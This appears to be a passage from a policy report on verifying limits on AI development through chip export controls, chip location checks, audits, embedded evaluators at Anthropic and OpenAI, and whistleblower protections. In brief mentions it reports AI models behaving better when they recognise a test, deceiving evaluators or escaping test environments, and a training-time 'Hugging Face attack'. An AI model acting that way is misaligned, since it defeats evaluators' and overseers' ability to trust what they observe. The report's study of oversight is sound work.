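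McGuire's question about later purchases matters because a ban on one company name does little if the same people can order under another. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that he also asked whether Nvidia's ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries, and that Huang told senators Nvidia was learning about affiliates from the press.

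The government did little better than the supplier. It added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Ten days before the listing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that four agencies wanted it and the Commerce Department was holding it up. Commerce has not explained the delay. RedState's sources say Singaporean investigators received limited American help when they tried to trace server shipments.

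Under the listing, exporters need a licence to supply Megaspeed, and officials will refuse applications by default, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). McGuire thinks the listing will have almost no effect, because the department left out a designation that extends a listing to goods made abroad, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. But a separate rule already covers the advanced chips wherever they are made, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. If so, the gap is mainly for weaker chips.

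### Asking a chip where it is

An enforcer could rely less on suppliers if chips reported their own location. In the simplest design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

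If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away. China's nearest province, Hainan, is about 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. The owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make a chip in China seem close enough to pass this test, because no signal could travel there and back in 10 milliseconds.

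The owner can still attack the chip itself. Someone who extracts its secret key can put the key in a cheap device in Singapore and ship the chip to Shanghai. Scher and Thiergart think that current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent tampering, and add that satellite positioning, the obvious alternative, can also be faked. A chip also has to be switched on to respond. The chips in Megaspeed's unopened boxes would not have responded, and an inspector could not have told from this whether they were still in storage or already in another country. A useful rule would need a deadline by which every chip sold must respond for the first time.

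The Chip Security Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would require location checks on the most advanced chips that American companies export, and would require exporters to report evidence of diversion. The bill was still before Congress when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee. The Korea Times reports that it has support from both parties and that lawmakers wanted to act on chip exports before the end of the year. Warren said at the hearing that Nvidia's lobbying had kept new chip restrictions out of the previous year's defence bill (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

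Nvidia offers a voluntary alternative, software called Fleet Intelligence. Huang told the committee that the company had introduced it to detect and prevent smuggling, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*. When Nvidia first described the software in late 2025, customers could choose to install it to monitor their own chips. It may help an honest company notice a theft, but a smuggler would not install it, so it can expose diversion only if Nvidia or a government investigates when a report is missing.

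### Renting chips in a third country

A location check does not show who is using the chip. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent advanced chips in a data centre in, for example, Malaysia without breaking American rules, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Nobody had to declare this use. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips this way.

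A rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes part of this route. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or about 20 other countries. A chip's total processing performance is its top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. That many could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days but would need more than ten years for 10²⁶.

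The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre later starts serving such a customer above the threshold, someone must get authorisation, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already do so must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face future export restrictions, The Vanguard USA reports. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exception for American companies that file reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved parties. The government is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the rule.

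Enforcement depends on what suppliers know, which will mostly be what the data centre tells them. The rule expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' owners, and to treat missing answers as a warning. Questions about lenders may reveal more than questions about owners. According to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), the Financial Times found that Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, had lent money in a deal for which Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged its entire business as collateral. A lender with such a claim can have a lot of influence over a company without owning any of it. The Commerce Department blacklisted both Apex and Megaspeed. Alibaba calls Apex's listing an error and says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

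A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of several data centres. Chips at sites that share computing resources or workloads count together towards the threshold, so a training run spread across all of these data centres should be counted as a whole. But each operator sees only its own part of the run and may honestly report that the customer is below the threshold.

### If China makes its own chips

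Nearly everything in this system depends on American companies designing the best chips and TSMC making them. The US government can demand Nvidia's sales records and threaten its customers. It has no such power over Huawei, which designs AI chips and has them made in China. Those chips do not cross a border on their way to a Chinese data centre, so they do not appear in customs records, and they would report their location to an American server only if the Chinese government agreed.

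Huang, who has a commercial interest in selling to China, has argued that the restrictions are speeding up this change. Chinese regulators have also blocked imports of Nvidia's less advanced chips after Washington approved them, apparently to protect domestic manufacturers. As Chinese-made chips become a larger share of the total, American records cover less of what an inspector needs to know, because even a complete record of Nvidia's sales would omit a cluster built entirely from Huawei chips.

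The two supply chains are not yet fully separate. In 2024, analysts who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a chip that TSMC had made, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. The order had apparently come through another company. Like Nvidia, TSMC knew who had placed the order but not who would end up with the chips. The November 2026 rule therefore requires chip factories to get a licence before shipping advanced chips for any designer who lacks official approval, Holland & Knight reports.

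Koopmanschap and Barten propose that a treaty track production at every chip factory and halt it at any that inspectors cannot track. They think this is feasible for now because a factory for frontier chips is too big and complicated to build in secret, and they expect hidden data centres to become undetectable well before hidden factories become practical. However, China would have to open its factories to foreign inspectors, which export controls have never required. If it refused, other governments would have to rely on satellites, electricity use and spies. Huawei's systems have so far used about twice as much power as Nvidia's for the same work, which would make a hidden cluster of them slightly easier to notice.

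## Auditors and resident inspectors

Power meters and customs records can show where a company's chips are, but not whether its researchers are using a new model to build the next one. To check a rule like Amodei's waiting period, an outsider has to go into the company. What the outsider learns will depend on who selects and pays them, what they may see, whether they visit or stay, who reads their findings, and whether anyone can halt the work as a result.

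### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the readings to the state's pollution board. The board certified the auditors, nobody could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose the right to work. Even so, regulators, auditors and factory owners all agreed that the results were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, which means many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

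In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the pollution board's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around two cities to new rules for two years.

| | Usual system | Experimental system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the factory | By the researchers, at random |
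| Payment | By the factory, about 24,000 rupees | From a central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

To check how honest audits were under the old rules, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of factories. They found that 29% of these audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, with many of the false figures just below it. Under the new rules, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, a fall of about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

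The factories then reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues presume that owners responded this way because they expected the board to receive more reliable reports. The board already reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, which would explain why those factories reacted most.

The experiment made all the changes in the table at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor who expected checks would still gain from a reputation for leniency if factories hired their own auditors.

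### What would work for AI audits

Every auditor in Gujarat was certified, so the clearest lesson for AI is that certification does little good if companies still hire their own auditors. A central fund would be easy to copy, since a government could charge developers a levy and use it to pay the auditors. Random assignment would be harder because only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment.

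Much of what AI auditors do has no good equivalent to the repeated readings. A second engineer can sample the same chimney ten days later and compare the two numbers, but two teams studying whether a model deceives its developer may use different tests and honestly disagree. A calculation of training FLOP would be easier to repeat, so this kind of audit suits a compute threshold better than a general duty to manage risk. The factories also had a regulator to fear, and without one, an auditor's accurate report may change nothing.

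The Gujarat auditors made appointments, so a factory could switch on its pollution controls for the day. An AI model that recognises a test may likewise behave better than usual. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason for letting outsiders work inside a company during development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that checks on finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier.

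### Inspectors who stay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, and normally keeps at least two at each site. They can go almost anywhere without notice, and they move on after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The plants' owners fund the commission through fees but have no say in who inspects them. An inspector who finds a serious danger reports it to the commission, which can order the reactor to shut down.

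In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a hole the size of an American football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through about six inches of steel over several years. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water.

Resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout. Congress's audit office found in 2004 that the inspectors had known about boric acid deposits but had not recognised how serious the deposits were. The owner had misled the commission about the inspections it carried out itself, and it later agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. In late 2001 the commission's staff had drafted an order to shut the reactor by the end of the year so workers could look for cracks, but their superiors let the reactor run until February.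 The commission's inspector general concluded that the cost of a shutdown to the owner had influenced that decision.

The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had almost complete access, and their regulator had the power to close the plant, but they still missed a hole that had been growing for years. This does not show that resident inspectors are useless, because the faults they catch early seldom become well known.

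The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave its resident inspectors a much narrower job. For 13 years, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, while up to 30 Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They watched the exits, measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and could ask to look inside a few missile containers a year, but they did not enter the production halls. Satellites could not do this job because Votkinsk was still making a permitted missile that looked like a banned one from the outside. The inspectors reported to their own governments and had no power to stop production.

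They had to answer a yes-or-no question, so they needed little access to secrets and no great scientific skill. They would have learned nothing about a second factory that Moscow had not declared. An AI evaluator judging whether a company is keeping its models under control has a task closer to that of the Davis-Besse inspectors, and could miss problems for the same reasons.

### The audits that American companies face

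In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor, and send the reports to a committee of independent directors. The one-page Accord is voluntary. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the Accord says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

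CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies and the administration agreed on dates on 3 December. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same day. An auditor could therefore start a month before there are any agreed standards to audit against.

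Under the Accord, the company picks the auditor and the company's directors receive the report. Under the usual system in Gujarat, companies also picked their auditors, but the auditors had to send their findings to a regulator, which the Accord does not require. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise competition concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

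Illinois will go further from January 2028 by requiring large developers to commission an independent audit every year. National Law Review reports that the auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted version and send it to the state. A company that fails to get an audit can be fined up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. Even for the smallest company covered, the larger fine would be only about 0.6% of a year's revenue. The company still hires the auditor, and much of the auditor's job is to check whether the company follows its own rules.

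California adopted laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. The process could keep out unqualified firms, but Gujarat's certificates did that too. A list of approved auditors would be more useful if the state also assigned them to companies, or repeated some of their audits and removed auditors who made errors.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. The terms the two companies have since agreed with evaluators differ a good deal.

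| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, announced in October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
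| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask for redactions; no results on models that it uses only internally |

Anthropic has given employee-level access to METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, and cannot veto its findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR had less freedom earlier in the year, when the companies participating in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approved what non-public information it could disclose. Anthropic's other evaluators still have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, can publish only with Anthropic's approval.

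OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each team member and decides whether to grant requests to see more, although Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Apollo may speak freely only to staff on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An engineer like the one at Brockway's third site would be very unlikely to come forward on those terms.

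Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it another way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the pilots, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which are less demanding. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

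An assessment that METR began at Anthropic in August, before either pledge, gives some idea of what access can achieve. METR compared the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates" how much AI development at the company was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

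If a company had to wait before using a new model in its research, its compliance would be judged on evidence of this kind, which outsiders could not have got from a published report. However, METR has only a rough estimate. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A regulator could use this estimate as a reason to look more closely, but would struggle to base a penalty on it. Neither company appears to have given its evaluators any power to stop a training run.

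### What Chinese regulators can demand

The Chinese state already has the legal power that these evaluators lack, but it applies at a different stage. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, explains that companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China may have to pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. Officials can inspect the training data and algorithms behind the service. The company doesn't choose these inspectors or negotiate what they may see.

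However, the duties apply because the company provides a public service. They do not require a developer to let an outside evaluator stay on site during training, and they do not seem to cover a model that a company keeps for its own research. Releasing weights for anyone to download may not count as providing a service either. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 mentions models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments, and asks developers to check safety during training, but it is only guidance. To enforce a limit on internal use, a government would need legal powers like China's over models that are still inside the company, where METR now works by invitation.

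### Secrets, expertise and independence

Companies object that an evaluator's report could help their competitors. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. But in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up in Anthropic's AI R&D would give others "a roadmap" for going faster and so increase the danger.

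That is a good reason to keep the evidence from rivals, but not from a government inspector bound to secrecy. Nuclear inspectors see confidential designs and report to a regulator that keeps those designs secret. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than no one seeing them, but the committee is part of the organisation being assessed. Even in Illinois, the state is due to receive the redacted report. METR partly remedies this by saying publicly when its conclusions depend on something a company has removed, so that readers know what they cannot check.

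Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is normal practice for security flaws, which criminals could otherwise exploit. It works less well for a limit on training, because a run like Brockway's could finish before the assessors publish their report.

The shortage of experts is harder to solve. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, and he expects six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's earlier assessment at Anthropic took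 the equivalent of two and a half full-time people 11 weeks.

Evaluators can use AI to read more. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they judged to have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes that admission; it appeared in Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI. Krell wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. Governments could also ask narrower questions, as they did in the missile treaty. A small team could more easily establish what day a company first used a model in its research than whether the company is safe.

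Evaluators may also be lenient with a company they depend on. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two firms already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they have other significant business. OpenAI chose Goodfire as its fourth assessor, alongside Apollo, METR and Transluce, but Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz likens to contract work.

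Refusing payment solves only part of the problem, because a company can still decline to invite a critical evaluator back. The nuclear commission shows that an industry can fund its own inspectors as long as it does not choose them. AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund, while a public body appointed the evaluators and decided what they could access. Alternatively, the government could employ the evaluators itself, as it would under the proposed SAFE AI Act.

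## Whistleblowers

Evaluators inside an AI company depend on what the company agrees to show them, but its employees already know much of what an evaluator would have to piece together. At Brockway's third site, the engineers know what the forbidden run is for, who ordered it and why the company left it out of its declaration. An enforcer needs at least one of them to tell someone who can stop the run while there is still time.

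### What insiders know

Instruments can't record intent, but an employee may have evidence of it. Brockway could blame a clerical error for the missing site, unless someone has kept the email telling staff to omit it. The table, adapted from Baker and colleagues, lists the people who would know about different breaches.

| Breach | What instruments might show | Who would know more |
|---|---|---|
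| A false description of a declared run | A result that inspectors can't reproduce | The researchers who did the work, the managers who ordered the false account, the engineers who forged the records |
| An undeclared run in a declared data centre | Computing time that the records don't explain | The staff who operate the cluster, researchers who altered their own projects to cover for the run |
| A hidden data centre | Heat, power use, missing chips | Builders, guards, maintenance workers, suppliers, and finance, purchasing and legal staff |

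Better concealment often requires more accomplices. An owner who put a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of building them, and the company's staff could report the project. A state that wanted to defeat a chip's security features would need people with rare skills. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, few enough for an inspectorate to approach most of them.

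Insiders may also know about a breach long before outsiders can find evidence of it. By the time TSMC reported that its chips had reached Huawei, millions of them had already gone to China, according to Lawfare. Some staff at the intermediary that ordered the chips presumably knew all along who the customer was.

### Thirty whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines who reports wrongdoing and what happens to them. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, answering 58 questions using interviews, news reports and academic work. Where the table gives a range, the lower figure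 counts only the clear cases and the higher figure also includes the unclear ones.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The whistleblowers were 45 on average and were usually mid-level employees or executives at large organisations. Many had more than one motive. Whistleblowers have a reason to describe their motives generously, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and looked at the incentives of colleagues who had stayed silent. The most common forms of retaliation were harassment and unfair dismissal, and four people received death threats.

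In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it lasted a median of about three years. The average was about seven years, with two cases lasting 26 and 38 years.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only well-known whistleblowers whose reports succeeded. It leaves out people who saw the same things and kept quiet, so it can't show that moral motives cause people to report. The 13% figure is probably too low, because anonymous reporters rarely become famous. The three-year median is probably too short, because wrongdoing that nobody exposes has no end date. The sample is also small. Even if it were a random sample of all whistleblowers, a result of 87% would be compatible with a true share from about 70% to 95%.

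A study of 26 people who reported drug companies avoids the bias towards famous whistleblowers, though all of them had brought lawsuits that could earn them a share of the money recovered. They too gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. Half had stress-related health problems such as panic attacks or insomnia.

### From discovery to outcome

One of the 30 was David Lochridge, director of marine operations at OceanGate, a company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. In January 2018 he gave managers a report on safety problems with the company's new submersible, and OceanGate fired him. He then complained to the federal workplace safety agency, which passed his concerns to the Coast Guard. OceanGate sued him for breach of confidentiality. Eight months after his complaint, the agency told him it had not begun to investigate and had 11 other cases ahead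 of his. He gave up a few months later. The submersible imploded in 2023, killing five people, and Coast Guard investigators called the slow handling of his complaint a missed opportunity.

Beri and Baker define an unsuccessful report as one that has no effect on the wrongdoing, so it is odd to count Lochridge's as a success. But his path was typical. Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, and at least 83% eventually went outside it. Doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent in at least 40% of cases, nearly as often as fear of retaliation.

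At least two thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but Brockway's run takes only 174 days. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, would give officials 60 days to decide whether a report is credible. If Brockway's engineer waited four months to report and officials then took the full 60 days, the formal investigation would start about six days after the run finished.

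### How much fraud comes to light

Employees can help enforcers uncover corporate fraud, but those who are named usually suffer for it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, that person was fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities.

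These were only the frauds that somebody found. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, the same economists estimated how many go undetected. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, and its clients had to find new auditors while investors and journalists examined them closely. If the former clients had been about as dishonest as other companies, and this scrutiny exposed nearly all of their frauds, then

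share of frauds normally detected ≈ rate found at other companies ÷ rate found at Andersen's former clients

The result was about one third. If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the true share is lower. Combining the two studies suggests that employees exposed only about 6% of all frauds, though the studies define fraud slightly differently.

Rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, where employees can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the detected frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. This comparison isn't an experiment, and health care differs in other ways, such as how much of its income comes from the government.

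The SEC has paid for tips since Congress set up a reward programme in 2010. A whistleblower whose information leads to a penalty of more than $1 million receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. In the 2024 financial year the agency received 24,980 tips and rewarded 47 people. Because cases take years to finish, the number of people rewarded is a poor measure of the quality of that year's tips. Beri and Baker report that the programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. In its *Issue Brief*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, puts the total at more than $6 billion over a decade. Neither figure measures how much the SEC would have recovered without paying anyone.

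For AI, Beri and Baker suggest a larger share than the SEC pays, because AI employees have lucrative careers to lose and companies have a lot to gain from cheating. The reward must stay below the penalty, or a company and an employee could break the law together, pay the fine and split the profit. But a percentage reward is useful only if the penalty is large. For example, 30% of Illinois's largest fine for a missing audit would be $900,000, which is less than some researchers have at stake in company shares.

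### The chance that somebody talks

Baker and colleagues base their confidence in insiders on the difficulty of keeping a large group silent. A simple model shows how much this depends on the individuals. Suppose that n people know of a breach, and that each has a probability p of reporting it in a given year to someone able to act. If they decide independently, then

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

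| Insiders | p = 0.1% | p = 0.5% | p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 22% | 64% |
| 287 (contributors to GPT-4) | 25% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 500 | 39% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,254 (contributors to Google's Gemini) | 71% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors on the companies' own lists. The counts leave out groups such as construction workers but include many people who might not know that a run was forbidden. At p = 0.5%, the chance of a report during Brockway's 174-day run would be 11% with 50 insiders and 70% with 500.

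Nobody knows the right value of p for an AI company, and the results are very sensitive to it. With 500 insiders, a report is nearly certain if p is 0.5% but less than 50% likely if p is 0.1%.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a severe test of the model. If 5,000 people understood what Biopreparat was for, as supposed earlier, they kept quiet for a total of 80,000 person-years before the first major defector left in 1989. At p = 0.5%, about 400 of them would have reported it. For 16 years of silence to have had at least an even chance, p must have been below 0.001%. Having many insiders is therefore little protection in a country where they have nobody to tell and may face a treason charge.

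The assumption of independence is just as important. Colleagues hear the same speeches from managers, fear the same lawyers and take cues from one another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has persuaded everyone to keep quiet, and otherwise each insider has a 1% chance of reporting. The average p is still 0.5%, but with 500 insiders the chance of a report falls from 92% to about 50%, and adding more insiders cannot raise it above 50%. In a large group, people may also assume that somebody else has already reported the problem. But one person's report can also encourage others to come forward.

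A violator can reduce the number of potential whistleblowers by vetting a small team and dividing up the work. Automation could reduce it further, though Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, including managers and data centre maintenance staff. They also raise the possibility of requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it would know about the deception.

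### Who the laws protect

Governments have little control over how many people know of a breach, but they can make those who do more likely to report it. The main laws and bills differ a lot in whom they protect.

| Law or bill | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, certain managers and colleagues | None |
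| New York's general labour law, in force | Current and former employees, some contractors | Breaches of any law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | None |
| EU whistleblower directive, covering the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer, national authorities, AI Office; the public in limited cases | None |
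| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, pending | Current and former employees, contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Employer and federal authorities | None |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, passed by the Senate | Anyone, including foreigners, with a few exceptions | Breaches of export controls | Commerce Department | 10–30% of fines collected |

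#### State and European law

The main complaint about SB 53 is that it covers too few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. An engineer who keeps the chips running at Brockway's third site would probably not count as someone who manages safety risks. She would have some protection under California's general labour law, which covers employees who report a breach of any law to the government. The narrow definition would harm her more if she wanted to report a danger that isn't illegal. SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, but that helps less if senior managers ordered the breach.

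Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in an opinion piece, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, that most states protect only people who report violations of law, and they name New York as the exception. Illinois also extended its general whistleblower law in 2025 to cover reports of substantial and specific dangers.

European law covers more people. An employer that dismisses someone who has reported a breach has to prove that it had another reason. The EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, several months before the legal protection took effect. The channel accepts only reports about breaches of the AI Act, but the Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a known danger may be a breach.

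#### The two bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed adding nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill.

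The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act has got further. The Senate passed it unanimously on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds. An amendment that Kean (2026) filed in June would attach it to a larger bill. It was not among the three chip measures that congressional leaders had cleared for the final defence bill by 3 December, which were the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

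Under the text the U.S. Senate passed, a person could report anonymously, directly or through a lawyer, although the department could require a name before paying a reward. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue for reinstatement, legal costs and twice the lost pay. Officials would have to update whistleblowers at least every 90 days, which would address the common doubt that anyone will act.

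American law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an illegal export, so a case like the $160 million one in Texas could in principle pay a whistleblower between $32 million and $96 million. But the reward is a share of what the government collects, and a smuggler's shell company may have no assets left to collect. *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*, a National Law Review article by a law firm that represents whistleblowers, describes some existing ways to earn a reward, including a Justice Department pilot programme and lawsuits over money owed to the government.

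This bill would reward someone for revealing that a company had smuggled chips to a hidden site, but it doesn't cover what the company does with chips it bought legally. None of the laws or bills in the table would pay Brockway's engineer for reporting a forbidden training run.

### Dangers that break no law
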